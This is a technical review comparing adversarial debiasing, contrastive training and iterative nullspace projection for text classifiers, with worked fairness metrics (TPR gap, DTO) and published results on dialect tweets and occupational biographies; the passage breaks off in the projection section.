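# Accuracy, fairness and training cost in debiasing classifiers: contrastive training compared with adversarial training and post-processing

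## What is being traded, and how it is measured

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes, such as a tweet to "happy" or "sad", or a biography to a profession. Most classifiers learn from labelled examples, and those that learn from biased examples often make more mistakes about some groups of people than about others. Debiasing means trying to narrow that difference by changing either the training or the trained model. The *protected attribute* is the group label, such as gender or dialect, on which a model's behaviour should not unfairly depend.

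Debiasing a classifier usually reduces its accuracy (the share of inputs it classifies correctly) or lengthens its training. Some methods take many times longer to train than an ordinary model. A comparison of methods therefore has to measure accuracy, fairness and training time. Researchers measure fairness in several ways, and these measures may give conflicting results.

### How the unequal treatment arises

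A classifier can become biased when the labels in its training data are correlated with a protected attribute. *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data* (Elazar and Goldberg, 2018) gives the example of CVs sorted into managerial and non-managerial candidates. The two groups may be equal in size, but because of existing social biases, few of the managerial candidates may be women. A classifier can then reduce its training errors by favouring men. Leaving gender out of the input is not enough to prevent this, because the classifier can use other features of the text that are correlated with gender.

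In the training set of a tweet collection that recurs in this literature, 80 per cent of the tweets in African American English are happy and 80 per cent of those in Standard American English are sad. A rule that looked only at dialect would therefore be right 80 per cent of the time. Suppose a tweet's content, apart from its dialect, makes "sad" twice as likely as "happy". If the tweet is in African American English, the dialect favours "happy" by four to one, so the combined odds are two to one for "happy", assuming the two kinds of evidence are independent. If it is in Standard American English, the combined odds are eight to one for "sad". A classifier that fits this training data well will thus misread mildly sad tweets in African American English as happy and mildly happy tweets in Standard American English as sad.

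Experiments with ordinary classifiers fit this account. In *Null It Out*, Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) trained a sentiment classifier on versions of these tweets with different amounts of skew. The gap between dialects in how often the classifier recognised a class correctly was 19 percentage points when the dialects were evenly mixed in both classes, and 45 points with an 80/20 skew. In *Systematic Evaluation of Predictive Fairness*, Han, Shen and colleagues (2022) varied the skew of the training set while keeping the test set fixed, and the undebiased model's accuracy and fairness both changed too. The 19-point gap without any skew suggests a second source of bias, possibly the pretrained model underneath the classifier, which already encodes demographic information.

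### Where a method can intervene

A neural classifier has two parts. An *encoder* turns the input into a vector of features, called the *representation*, and a final classifier, often a single linear layer, uses the representation to predict a class. Many of the experiments keep a large pretrained encoder *frozen*, which means that its weights stay fixed while training updates only a few small layers on top of it.

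*fairlib* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2022), a paper on a software library of 14 debiasing methods, sorts the methods by the stage at which they act. Some rebalance the data before training, and these serve mainly as a point of comparison for the three approaches in this report. Two of the three act during training. *Adversarial debiasing* trains an encoder to do its task while making it harder for a discriminator, a second network, to predict the protected attribute from the encoder's representation. *Contrastive training* adds a loss that pulls chosen pairs of representations together, typically pairs from the same class, and pushes other pairs apart. The third approach, *post-processing*, starts from a trained model and either projects group information out of its features or adjusts its decision thresholds.

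Nearly every method has a *trade-off setting*, a number that controls how strongly it debiases. In adversarial and contrastive training this is the weight of the extra loss, and in projection it is the number of projections. The methods in the library require the protected attribute of each training example, which is often unavailable outside a benchmark.

### Fairness as equal rates

The fairness definitions used here require different rates to be equal across groups. *Demographic parity* holds when the model makes each prediction at the same rate for every group, whatever the true labels are. *Equal opportunity* requires equal true positive rates (TPR), where the TPR is the share of a class's members that the model correctly assigns to it. *Equalised odds* also requires equal false positive rates. Equal opportunity originally referred to a single advantageous outcome, such as getting a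 loan. With many classes, researchers treat each class in turn as the positive one.

The *TPR gap* for a class is the difference between two groups in true positive rate. De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019) prove in *Bias in Bios* that this gap can make under-representation worse. If a group is a minority in an occupation and also has the lower true positive rate there, its share of the people correctly identified is smaller than its share of the occupation. For example, if women are 14.8 per cent of surgeons and a recruiter's software recognises 60 per cent of the female surgeons but 70 per cent of the male ones, women make up about 13 per cent of the surgeons it finds.

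To get one number from many classes, most of the papers take the root mean square of the TPR gaps. With $C$ classes and two groups $a$ and $b$,

$$\mathrm{GAP}=\sqrt{\frac{1}{C}\sum_{y=1}^{C}\left(\mathrm{TPR}_{y,a}-\mathrm{TPR}_{y,b}\right)^2}$$

In percentage points, a GAP of 0 is perfectly even. The *fairness score* is 100 minus GAP, so that higher is fairer. An invented test of 400 tweets, 100 for each combination of group and sentiment, shows the calculation:

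| Group | True sentiment | Predicted happy | Predicted sad | TPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | happy | 90 | 10 | 90% |
| A | sad | 30 | 70 | 70% |
| B | happy | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| B | sad | 20 | 80 | 80% |

The model is right about 300 tweets, so its accuracy is 75 per cent. The TPR gap is 30 points for happy tweets and 10 for sad ones. GAP is therefore $\sqrt{(30^2+10^2)/2}\approx 22.4$, and the fairness score is 77.6. Squaring gives the larger gap more weight; a plain average would be 20. Some researchers report only the largest gap, which here is 30. *Fair Enough* (Han, Baldwin and Cohn, 2023) lists a dozen such ways of aggregating, each based on its own assumptions about what fairness is.

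The predictions in the same table also fail the other tests, by different amounts. Group A receives the prediction "happy" 60 per cent of the time and group B 40 per cent, which breaches demographic parity by 20 points. The false positive rates for "happy" are 30 and 20 per cent. This 10-point difference is the same as the TPR gap for sad tweets, because every sad tweet not labelled "happy" is labelled "sad". A GAP of zero therefore amounts to equalised odds in a task with two classes, but guarantees only equal true positive rates in a task with 28.

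A perfect classifier has a GAP of zero, but it violates demographic parity wherever the groups differ in their labels. A classifier that gives every input the same answer also has a GAP of zero, because its true positive rate is 100 per cent for both groups in one class and zero for both groups in all the others. A fairness score is therefore hard to interpret without the classifier's accuracy.

### Leakage

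Other measures assess how much the model's features reveal about the group. *Leakage* is the accuracy of a separately trained classifier, the attacker, at predicting the protected attribute from a representation or an output. Elazar and Goldberg train the attacker after the main model is finished. They use data that balance group against label, because otherwise the attacker could detect sentiment and infer the group from that.

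Han, Baldwin and Cohn (2021), in *Diverse Adversaries for Mitigating Bias in Training*, measure leakage at the last hidden layer, which feeds the final classifier, and at the output, which is the model's score for each class. With two groups of equal size, guessing gives a leakage of 50 per cent. Their attacker is linear, as it is in several later papers, so a low figure does not rule out that a more flexible attacker would succeed. Leakage and GAP also measure different things, since a representation may contain group information that the final classifier never uses.

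### Accuracy and fairness in one picture

Running one method at many trade-off settings produces many models, each of which can be plotted by its accuracy and fairness. The *Pareto frontier* consists of the models for which no other model is better on one measure and at least as good on the other. The frontiers of two methods often cross, in which case neither method is better at every level of fairness.

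Han, Baldwin and Cohn (2021), in *Balancing out Bias*, brought in a single figure from the study of problems with several objectives. *Distance to the optimum*, or DTO, is the straight-line distance between a model and an ideal point. With perfect accuracy and perfect fairness as the ideal,

$$\mathrm{DTO}=\sqrt{(100-\mathrm{accuracy})^2+(100-\mathrm{fairness})^2}$$

Lower is better. The model in the table has a DTO of $\sqrt{25^2+22.4^2}\approx 33.5$.

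DTO treats a point of accuracy and a point of fairness as interchangeable, so it can improve even when a change helps neither group. Suppose an engineer makes the model worse for group A, so that it recognises only 60 of that group's happy tweets, the same number as for group B. The model now misclassifies 30 more tweets and corrects none. Accuracy falls to 67.5 and GAP falls to 7.1, so DTO improves slightly, to 33.3. Raising group B to 90 instead would improve DTO much more, to 18.9.

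DTO also depends on the choice of ideal point. *fairlib* measures the distance from a score of 100 on both accuracy and fairness. Han and colleagues originally divided each score by the best that any method had reached on the dataset, then measured the distance from 1 on both. *Balancing the Scales* (2024) also takes the best observed scores as its ideal but does not divide by them. If the best observed accuracy were 80 and the best observed fairness 90, the model in the table would score 33.5 by the first convention, 0.151 by the second and 13.3 (or 0.133, on a scale from 0 to 1) by the third. DTO values from different papers are therefore comparable only if the papers use the same convention.

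DTO measures a model's distance from an ideal point, and the choice of that point can change how two models rank. Suppose one model has accuracy 72 and fairness 100, and another has accuracy 82 and fairness 90. If the ideal point is accuracy 82 and fairness 100, they tie at a distance of 10. If it is 100 and 100, the first model's distance is 28 and the second's is 20.6. Han and colleagues show that, in general, moving the ideal point towards perfect accuracy favours the more accurate model. DTO also describes a single model rather than a whole frontier, so comparing methods requires choosing one model to represent each, and papers differ in how they do this.

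### The dialect tweets

Much of the comparison relies on two datasets. The dialect tweets come from a corpus that Blodgett, Green and O'Connor (2016), in *Demographic Dialectal Variation in Social Media*, built from 59.2 million public messages sent in 2013 by 2.8 million users in the United States whose location was known. They matched each message to the census area it came from, typically home to 600 to 3,000 people, and averaged the racial and ethnic make-up of each user's areas. A statistical model then learned which words were associated with each demographic category and estimated the mix of categories in every tweet. The model can still identify a message from a largely Black neighbourhood as Standard American English if its wording is typical of that dialect.

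Nobody asked the users their race. Blodgett and colleagues call the census figures a "rough proxy" for the demographics of an author and a neighbourhood, and stress that not all African Americans speak African American English and not all of its speakers are African American. Later papers often label the attribute "race", but they measure how evenly a classifier treats two kinds of language.

Elazar and Goldberg added the sentiment labels. They picked out emojis that express positive or negative feeling, discarded tweets that contained both kinds, labelled the rest by the kind they contained, and deleted the emojis from the text. When they read through their classifier's mistakes, they found that many of the tweets were ambiguous, which limits the accuracy that any method can reach. They also kept only tweets whose dialect label had a confidence above 80 per cent. They acknowledge that this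 makes the data an extreme case in which language strongly predicts the group.

Most later papers use the same version, which has 100,000 training tweets deliberately skewed so that dialect predicts sentiment: 40,000 happy and 10,000 sad tweets in African American English, and 10,000 happy and 40,000 sad tweets in Standard American English. The usual test set of 8,000 tweets has equal numbers of all four combinations. Using dialect to predict sentiment therefore improves accuracy in training but not on the test set, so debiasing can raise accuracy as well as fairness. The usual encoder is DeepMoji, a frozen model pretrained to predict the emojis in 1.2 billion tweets.

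### The biographies

De-Arteaga and colleagues collected the second dataset from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They searched for lines that open with a name followed by "is a" and an occupation, and kept the 28 most frequent occupations. The first sentence of each biography supplies the occupation label, and the classifier receives only the rest. They inferred gender from the pronouns, reasoning that people mostly write such biographies about themselves in the third person or have someone who knows them do it. They acknowledge that this binary scheme leaves out people who fit neither category, and that people with online biographies differ from the overall workforce.

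The original collection has 397,340 biographies, of which 65 per cent are for training. Later researchers had to scrape the web again after some pages had disappeared, so their copies differ slightly and typically have about 257,000 training examples. The gender skew within occupations is natural, and the test set shares it. In the training counts that Han and colleagues publish, women are 93 per cent of dietitians, 91 per cent of nurses, 15 per cent of surgeons and 10 per cent of rappers. The bias of ordinary classifiers follows these proportions. For a simple word-based model, De-Arteaga and colleagues found a correlation of 0.85 between the share of women in an occupation and the TPR gap in women's favour. The correlation was still 0.74 after they deleted first names and gendered pronouns.

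The occupations also vary greatly in size. Professors make up 30 per cent of the training set, so a model that always answered "professor" would have an accuracy of about 30 per cent and a perfect fairness score. There are only 911 rappers, 88 of them women, but GAP gives both occupations the same weight. A test set with the same proportions has about 34 female rappers, so changing one prediction moves their true positive rate by about three percentage points.

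## Adversarial debiasing on tweets in two dialects

The dialect tweets are a good test for adversarial debiasing because a classifier can do better on their training set by using dialect as a shortcut. The technique came from image recognition, where Ganin and Lempitsky (2014), in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation*, wanted a classifier trained on one kind of image, such as synthetic pictures, to work on another kind for which they had no labels. They trained the network's features so that a second classifier could not distinguish the two kinds of image. Debiasing uses the same procedure with groups of people in place of kinds of image.

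### The objective and one training step

For the tweets, the classifier predicts the sentiment and the discriminator the dialect from the encoder's representation $h$. Both predictions have a cross-entropy loss, which is low when the network gives the right answer a high probability. Write $M$ for the encoder and classifier together, $A$ for the discriminator, $y$ and $g$ for the true sentiment and dialect, and $\hat y$ and $\hat g$ for the predictions. The objective is

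$$\min_{M}\max_{A}\;\mathcal{X}(y,\hat y)-\lambda\,\mathcal{X}(g,\hat g)$$

where $\mathcal{X}$ is the cross-entropy and $\lambda$ is the trade-off setting. The main model minimises the whole expression, so it lowers its own loss and raises the discriminator's. The discriminator maximises the expression, but it affects only the second term, and because of the minus sign it does this by lowering its own loss. A solution is a saddle point, where neither side can gain by changing its own weights alone.

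Training approaches such a point in small steps. In each step the network processes a batch of tweets and computes both losses. Backpropagation then works out the gradients, which tell how much each loss would change if a given weight changed slightly. The classifier's weights move so as to reduce the sentiment loss, and the discriminator's weights move so as to reduce the dialect loss. Between the encoder and the discriminator sits a *gradient reversal layer*. It passes $h$ on unchanged in the forward direction, but multiplies the gradient by $-\lambda$ on the way back. An encoder weight $\theta$ therefore changes as follows:

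$$\theta\leftarrow\theta-\mu\left(\frac{\partial L_y}{\partial\theta}-\lambda\frac{\partial L_g}{\partial\theta}\right)$$

Here $L_y$ and $L_g$ are the losses for sentiment and dialect, and $\mu$ is the learning rate. Ganin and Lempitsky point out that without the reversal, the encoder would learn to make the groups easier to tell apart.

Suppose that for one encoder weight the gradient is −0.5 for the sentiment loss and −0.8 for the dialect loss, so increasing the weight would improve both predictions. With $\lambda=0$ and a learning rate of 0.1, the weight rises by 0.05. With $\lambda=0.5$ the combined gradient is −0.5 + 0.4 = −0.1, and the weight rises by only 0.01. With $\lambda=1$ the combined gradient is +0.3, so the weight falls by 0.03. The encoder then loses some information that is useful for sentiment because that information also reveals dialect. In the next step the discriminator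 adjusts to the changed representation.

Gradient reversal updates the adversary and the rest of the network in a single pass. *Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations* (2018) instead alternates between them, updating each while holding the other fixed. Some recent work still uses the single pass, including *Mitigating Demographic Disparities in Explanation-Human Alignment via Rationale Regularization* (2026).

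Neither procedure guarantees that training converges. Cross-entropy has no upper limit, so the encoder can keep raising the discriminator's loss by making it confidently wrong. But a discriminator that is wrong about dialect 90 per cent of the time still receives information about dialect, since inverting its answers would make it right 90 per cent of the time. Its next updates can invert them, and the encoder and discriminator may keep reversing each other's changes.

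A discriminator loss that stays at the level of guessing is also ambiguous, because either the encoder is hiding the group or the discriminator never learned anything. *Accuracy Is Not Enough* (2026), an audit of models that predict students' answers, varied $\lambda$ to check whether the discriminator could learn. At $\lambda=1$ its loss ended within 0.005 of the guessing level. At $\lambda=0.1$ the same discriminator learned to predict the group from some of the models, which rules out a fault in the code.

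Li, Baldwin and Cohn (2018), in *Towards Robust and Privacy-preserving Text Representations*, applied the objective to text. Their part-of-speech tagger, which labels words as nouns, verbs and so on, became more accurate for both sexes and both age groups, and the accuracy gap between older and younger authors fell from 1.5 points to 0.3. On African American English from lyrics, subtitles and tweets, none of it in the training data, average accuracy rose from 71.7 to 77.0 per cent. They suspect that the adversarial loss acts as a regulariser, which makes the model less likely to fit accidental features of the training data. Their set of labelled reviews had only 600 sentences, and a model can easily fit such features in a set that small.

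### An adversary on the prediction

Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell (2018), in *Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning*, attached the adversary to the model's output instead of its representation. The adversary's inputs determine which kind of fairness the method promotes. An adversary that receives only the predicted probabilities pushes the model towards demographic parity. One that also receives the true label pushes it towards equalised odds, because the predictions then help the adversary identify the group only if they contain information about it that the label does not.

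They also changed the update. With $L_P$ for the predictor's loss and $L_A$ for the adversary's, the predictor's weights $W$ move against

$$\nabla_W L_P-\mathrm{proj}_{\nabla_W L_A}\nabla_W L_P-\alpha\nabla_W L_A$$

The first and last terms together match gradient reversal, with $\alpha$ in place of $\lambda$. The middle term removes the part of the task gradient that lies along the adversary's gradient. For example, suppose a predictor has two weights, a task gradient of (−3, −1), an adversary gradient of (−1, 0) and $\alpha=1$. Without the middle term, the combined gradient is (−2, −1), so the first weight rises, which lowers the adversary's loss. With the middle term, the combined gradient is (1, −1), so the first weight falls and the second rises.

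The test used the Adult dataset, in which a model predicts from census records whether a person earns more than $50,000. Debiasing lowered accuracy from 86.0 to 84.5 per cent. It reduced the difference between men and women in true positive rate from 8.2 points to 1.1, and the difference in false positive rate from 6.7 points to 0.5. The published counts show that the true positive rates became nearly equal almost entirely because the model found fewer of the high-earning men. It found 1,840 of the 3,256 high-earning men, down from 2,062, and 327 of the 590 high-earning women, up from 325. It also wrongly placed 313 women in the high-income class, up from 120.

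The first models often ended up closer to demographic parity than to equalised odds. Zhang and colleagues solved this by increasing $\alpha$ with the square root of the number of steps while reducing the predictor's learning rate. They call adversarial training "hard to get right and often touchy" and warn that wrong settings make it diverge quickly. They prove that the method reaches the chosen kind of fairness, but the proof assumes that both networks converge. It also makes an assumption about the shape of the adversary's loss that they concede does not hold for most neural networks.

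Later tests support the warning. *FFB* (Han, Chi and colleagues, 2023) is a large benchmark of methods that act during training. For most of them, a higher trade-off setting gave a fairer model. The exception was an adversary on the predictions, whose accuracy and fairness scores followed no consistent pattern. Where the adversary attaches may matter here. Another adversarial method in the benchmark, from *Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations*, attaches it to the representation and had the steadiest fairness scores during training.

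### Several discriminators instead of one

A single discriminator can do well by relying on the most obvious signs of the group, and training may then push the encoder to hide only those. Dialect shows in many features of a tweet, so an encoder can suppress one and leave the others. In the corpus the tweets come from, Blodgett and colleagues found that spellings such as "iont" for "I don't" and "sumn" for "something" were hundreds of times more probable in the language their model associated with African American neighbourhoods. Constructions such as "I be tripping", where "be" marks a habit, were about 12 times as common there as in the language associated with white neighbourhoods.

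Elazar and Goldberg tried three ways of strengthening the adversary. Enlarging its hidden layer from 300 units to as many as 8,000 did not help on the sentiment task. Raising $\lambda$ to 5 stopped the sentiment classifier from learning at all. They also tried an ensemble of discriminators with different random starting weights, hoping that each would pick up a different aspect of the text. On the skewed tweets, an attacker trained afterwards recovered the dialect 61 per cent of the time with one discriminator, 71 per cent with two and 59 per cent with five, so a small ensemble can do worse than a single discriminator. On the other tweets in their study, using ten discriminators also stopped the classifier from learning the main task.

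Part of the instability follows from the arithmetic. Elazar and Goldberg add up the discriminators' losses, so if five discriminators all learn the same thing, they push the encoder five times as hard as one. In their 2021 paper, Han and colleagues avoid this by averaging over the $k$ discriminators:

$$-\frac{\lambda}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\mathcal{X}(g,\hat g_{A_j})$$

The discriminators have the same architecture, inputs and optimiser, and only their starting weights differ. Averaging their losses does not make them differ more, and Han and colleagues found that they tend to learn similar features. The average of $k$ nearly equal losses is about the same as one of them, so the ensemble behaves like a single discriminator.

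Their remedy is a penalty on similarity, borrowed from Bousmalis, Trigeorgis and colleagues (2016), in *Domain Separation Networks*, who used it to separate the features peculiar to one kind of image from those that two kinds share. Let $H_i$ be a matrix of the hidden features that discriminator $i$ computes, with one row for each tweet in the batch and one column for each feature. The penalty is

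$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{diff}}=\lambda_{\mathrm{diff}}\sum_{i\neq j}\left\|H_i^{\top}H_j\right\|_F^2$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F^2$ is the sum of the squares of a matrix's entries. To get one entry of $H_i^{\top}H_j$, multiply a feature of one discriminator by a feature of the other for every tweet, and add up the products. Suppose there are four tweets and each discriminator has one feature. If both features take the values (1, 1, −1, −1), the sum is 4 and its square is 16. If the second feature is (1, −1, 1, −1) instead, the sum is 0 and there is no penalty. The penalty therefore favours discriminators whose features are orthogonal, which forces them to find different evidence of the dialect.

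The penalty also disappears if the features shrink to zero. Han and colleagues regard this as an advantage because it keeps the features small, but as a result, too high a $\lambda_{\mathrm{diff}}$ prevents the discriminators from learning their task. The risk grows with the number of discriminators because the penalty is a sum over pairs, not an average. Three discriminators contribute 6 terms and eight contribute 56.

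### The 2021 experiment

Han and colleagues tested the diverse ensemble on the usual skewed training set and balanced test set. The frozen DeepMoji encoder turned each tweet into 2,304 numbers. On top of the encoder, they trained two layers of 300 units and a linear classifier for sentiment. Each discriminator had three layers, with 256 units in each hidden layer. They set $\lambda$ to 0.8 using the single discriminator and kept that value for both ensembles. The plain ensemble had three discriminators, which gave it about as many parameters as the diverse ensemble.

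They report the TPR gap for one sentiment and the gap in true negative rate (TNR), which is the TPR gap for the other sentiment because there are only two classes. The last column below combines the two average gaps into a single figure, GAP. The other figures are means and standard deviations over ten runs with different random seeds.

| Model | Accuracy (%) | TPR gap | TNR gap | GAP from the averages |
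|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 71.6 ± 0.1 | 31.8 ± 0.3 | 48.4 ± 0.3 | 41.0 |
| One discriminator | 74.3 ± 0.4 | 13.0 ± 3.8 | 28.6 ± 3.6 | 22.2 |
| Plain ensemble | 74.1 ± 1.0 | 12.0 ± 3.5 | 31.8 ± 3.2 | 24.0 |
| Diverse ensemble | 74.5 ± 0.3 | 8.4 ± 1.8 | 24.7 ± 2.1 | 18.5 |

Most of the improvement comes from the first discriminator, which nearly halves GAP and adds almost three points of accuracy. The plain ensemble is no better overall, since its TPR gap is slightly smaller but its TNR gap is larger and its accuracy varies more between runs. The diverse ensemble narrows both gaps by about four points compared with the single discriminator. Each reduction is roughly three standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance differences between seeds. The diverse ensemble's 0.3-point lead in accuracy is much less certain. Its results also varied less between runs than those of either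 of the other adversarial models.

Like Li and colleagues, Han and colleagues attribute the gain in accuracy to regularisation. A more specific reason is that the test set is balanced, so relying on dialect does not improve accuracy on it. By comparison, iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which removes group information from features the model has already learned, lowered accuracy to 68.5 per cent and left gaps of 25.1 and 40.7.

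As a further baseline, Han and colleagues sorted DeepMoji's own emoji predictions into happy and sad without any training on the tweets. Accuracy was only 61.4 per cent, but the gaps were 0.5 and 18.0, far smaller than those of the standard model. Much of the standard model's bias therefore came from the skewed training set. Some of it was already in the pretrained encoder, which none of the methods updated. Adversarial training narrowed the gaps, but a linear attacker could still predict the dialect from the last hidden layer about 84 per cent of the time.

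Han and colleagues also varied $\lambda$ for the single discriminator. As it rose from 0.01 to about 1, both gaps shrank steadily and accuracy improved for both dialects. They chose the value with the best accuracy. From about 16 upwards, the bias grew again. They give no reason for this, but at such values the adversarial term far outweighs the sentiment loss, and the encoder may be adjusting mainly to the discriminator's latest errors. Raising $\lambda$ therefore does not reliably make the model fairer, and a search over $\lambda$ has to measure fairness at each value.

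Varying the penalty weight $\lambda_{\mathrm{diff}}$ produced a similar pattern. At low values the diverse ensemble behaved like the plain one, whether it had three, five or eight discriminators. Results improved as the weight rose to about 5,000, but at higher values accuracy fell and the gaps widened. Using more than three discriminators brought little benefit.

### Giving the discriminator the true label

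An ordinary discriminator is not given the tweet's sentiment, which causes a problem when the data are skewed. Even if a representation contained only the true sentiment, the discriminator could correctly predict the dialect of 80 per cent of the training tweets because of the 80/20 skew. The adversarial loss would then penalize the encoder for representing sentiment, which is its task. In effect, the method trains the classifier for demographic parity, while the researchers measure equal opportunity.

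Han, Baldwin and Cohn (2022), in *Towards Equal Opportunity Fairness through Adversarial Learning*, gave the discriminator the true sentiment label as an input. Because the discriminator already has this label, the encoder is not penalized for representing sentiment and only has to remove information that distinguishes the dialects within one sentiment class. The classifier does not receive the label as input, and the discriminator is used only during training.

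The label enters through an extra layer in front of the discriminator. The layer contains one projection $m^{s}$ that all classes share and one projection $m'_j$ for each class $j$. For a tweet of class $y$ the discriminator receives

$$h^{a}=m^{s}(h)+m'_{y}(h)$$

For a happy tweet, it thus combines the shared features with features specific to happy tweets. Appending the label to $h$ would be a weaker change, because it would only shift the inputs to the discriminator's first hidden layer by a constant for each class. Separate projections let the discriminator use different directions to detect dialect in different classes.

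The experiment used both the tweets and the biographies, with five runs per method. For the biographies, the groups were the four combinations of gender and economic status (wealthy or not, judged by the person's country). The researchers tried values of $\lambda$ from 0.001 to 1,000. For each method they then picked the fairest model on the development set, a separate set of examples for choosing settings, among those that gave up at most 5 per cent of accuracy. The test results were:

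| Method | Tweets: accuracy | Tweets: fairness | Biographies: accuracy | Biographies: fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 72.3 ± 0.5 | 61.2 ± 1.4 | 81.5 ± 0.2 | 55.5 ± 3.0 |
| One discriminator | 68.1 ± 10.1 | 92.9 ± 4.1 | 77.2 ± 3.0 | 62.0 ± 2.2 |
| One discriminator with label | 70.3 ± 0.5 | 95.2 ± 1.2 | 77.6 ± 2.4 | 63.7 ± 2.6 |
| Diverse ensemble | 71.9 ± 0.5 | 94.7 ± 1.4 | 78.1 ± 1.4 | 62.6 ± 1.9 |
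| Diverse ensemble with label | 72.4 ± 1.0 | 95.9 ± 1.6 | 77.5 ± 1.7 | 63.7 ± 3.5 |

The fairness scores for the biographies can't be compared with those from studies of gender alone, because this version of GAP adds up how far each of the four groups' true positive rates is from the overall rate. For the tweets, which have two groups of equal size, this version equals the usual GAP.

The diverse ensemble has a much higher fairness score here than in 2021, when its GAP of 18.5 corresponded to a score of 81.5. It is also less accurate, at 71.9 per cent, down from 74.5. The learning rate and the way of choosing a model had both changed. In 2021 the researchers set $\lambda$ for accuracy, and in 2022 they looked for the fairest model within an accuracy limit.

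On the tweets, average accuracy and fairness are both higher when the single discriminator is given the label, but the difference in accuracy may come from one failed run of the ordinary discriminator. That discriminator's accuracy has a standard deviation of 10.1 points, and four runs at about 72.6 per cent and one at 50 would give almost exactly the reported mean and deviation. If the failed run gave every tweet the same answer, its fairness score would be 100, and the other four would need to average about 91 to match the reported fairness, with a deviation close to the published one. The label's main benefits would then be fewer failed runs and greater fairness than in the successful ordinary runs, with slightly lower accuracy.

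On the biographies, the label adds one or two points of fairness, which is less than the standard deviations. The advantage is somewhat larger with a limit of 10 per cent instead of 5. The diverse ensemble then scores 71.6 for fairness with the label and 68.8 without it, both at about 73 per cent accuracy. On the tweets, the looser limit made the label-aware ensemble less accurate and less fair, because the model that was fairest on the development set was not the fairest on the test set.

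Han and colleagues also checked whether the extra parameters alone explained the gains. On the tweets, a larger discriminator without the label reached an accuracy of 72.5 and a fairness score of 92.0. Its distance to the optimum (DTO) was 28.7, better than the label-aware discriminator's 30.1, but its fairness did not rise further under the looser limit. Appending the label to the representation helped little. Training a separate discriminator for each class worked better, and on the biographies, under the 5 per cent limit, its DTO was 41.2, lower than the shared design's 42.6. Averaged over both datasets and both limits, the shared design was ahead by about one point.

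## Iterative nullspace projection on biographies, and the projections that followed

Iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which Ravfogel and colleagues published in 2020, finds and removes the directions in a trained model's features that predict the protected attribute. Each step needs only a linear classifier and some matrix algebra. INLP doesn't change the encoder, whereas adversarial debiasing changes it while it is still learning its task, so a badly tuned adversary can spoil the whole model.

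### One round, worked by hand

In the biographies the protected attribute is gender. BERT, a pretrained language model that stays frozen, turns each biography into a vector $x$ of 768 numbers. A linear classifier then learns to predict gender from these vectors. It gives each vector a score $w\cdot x$, where $w$ is its vector of weights, and predicts one gender above a threshold and the other below it. With $w$ scaled to length 1, INLP replaces every $x$ by

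$$Px=x-(w\cdot x)\,w,\qquad P=I-ww^{\top}$$

The new vector scores zero whatever $x$ was, so this classifier can no longer distinguish between people. The vectors that score zero make up the *nullspace* of $w$, which gives the method its name.

Suppose there are only two features and the classifier has weights (0.6, 0.8). A biography with features (2, 1) has a score of 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2. Subtracting twice the weights, (1.2, 1.6), leaves (0.8, −0.6), which has a score of 0.48 − 0.48 = 0.

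One round is rarely enough. Suppose the women's vectors average (2, 1) and the men's average (−2, −1). After the projection, the averages are (0.8, −0.6) and (−0.8, 0.6). They are 2 apart instead of 4.5, but a new classifier can still use the difference. The first projection left this difference because the first classifier weighs features by their reliability. The averages differ more in the first feature, but if that feature also varies more within each gender, the classifier relies mainly on the second.

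INLP therefore trains a second classifier on the projected vectors, projects again, and repeats this for a chosen number of rounds. With two groups, each round removes one dimension. Two rounds would leave nothing of the example's two-dimensional vectors, but BERT's features have 768 dimensions, so 468 remain after 300 rounds. After the last round, the engineer trains a new final layer to predict the profession from the projected features, because the old layer learned its weights on the features before projection.

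The rounds do not undo one another. Gradient descent from zero weights only ever adds multiples of the training vectors to the weights. After the first round all the training vectors are orthogonal to $w_1$, so the second classifier's weights are orthogonal to it too. The same holds in every later round, and $n$ rounds amount to a single projection:

$$P=I-w_1w_1^{\top}-\dots-w_nw_n^{\top}$$

Ravfogel and colleagues also prove a limit on the damage from each round of projection. A round changes the distance between two vectors by at most the difference between their classifier scores, so two biographies with equal scores stay exactly the same distance apart. The changes can still add up over 300 rounds.

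Earlier projection methods removed directions that people had chosen, such as the difference between the vectors for "he" and "she". After ten such directions were removed from word vectors, a linear classifier could still tell male-associated from female-associated words with 80.7 per cent accuracy, compared with 54.4 per cent after ten rounds of INLP. Gender evidently also shows in the features in ways that people do not think of.

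### What linear guarding covers

The procedure aims for *linear guarding*, meaning that no linear classifier should predict the attribute better than by always guessing the larger group. On the word vectors, 35 rounds achieved this, reducing a linear classifier's accuracy from 100 to 49.3 per cent. A small neural network still recovered gender 85.0 per cent of the time. The guarantee is therefore useful only if the layer that uses the features is linear. It also assumes that the training data resemble the data the model will later run on.

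Guarding gender across a whole dataset does not guarantee that it is guarded within a subset, such as a single profession. For example, suppose a feature is 1 for female nurses and male surgeons and −1 for male nurses and female surgeons, with equal numbers of all four. Its average is zero for both genders, so on its own it does not predict gender across the dataset, but among nurses it identifies gender perfectly. The TPR gap compares men and women within one profession, so a final layer that uses this feature can have a large gap despite the guarding.

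For this reason, Ravfogel and colleagues train each round's classifier on the members of a single randomly chosen profession. With 300 rounds and 28 professions, each profession gets about 11 rounds. The restriction should also protect information about the task. Across the whole dataset, profession predicts gender, so a classifier trained on everyone would pick up directions that separate nurses from surgeons, and the projection would then delete them. Among nurses alone, those directions don't help predict gender. Giving an adversarial discriminator the true label serves the same purpose.

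Even so, the method does not enforce equal true positive rates. Ravfogel and colleagues define fairness as the classifier being oblivious to the attribute. They say this is not generally equivalent to equal opportunity or equalised odds, although it tended to occur alongside them in their experiments.

### The original results

The biography experiment used 255,710 biographies for training and 98,344 for testing. It used three kinds of features: a bag of words, which records which words occur in the text; FastText, which represents each word by a pretrained vector and adds the vectors up; and BERT. FastText and BERT both stayed frozen.

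| Features | Rounds | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | GAP before | GAP after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 100 | 78.2 | 80.1 | 20.3 | 12.4 |
| FastText | 150 | 78.1 | 73.0 | 18.4 | 8.9 |
| BERT | 300 | 80.9 | 75.2 | 18.4 | 9.5 |

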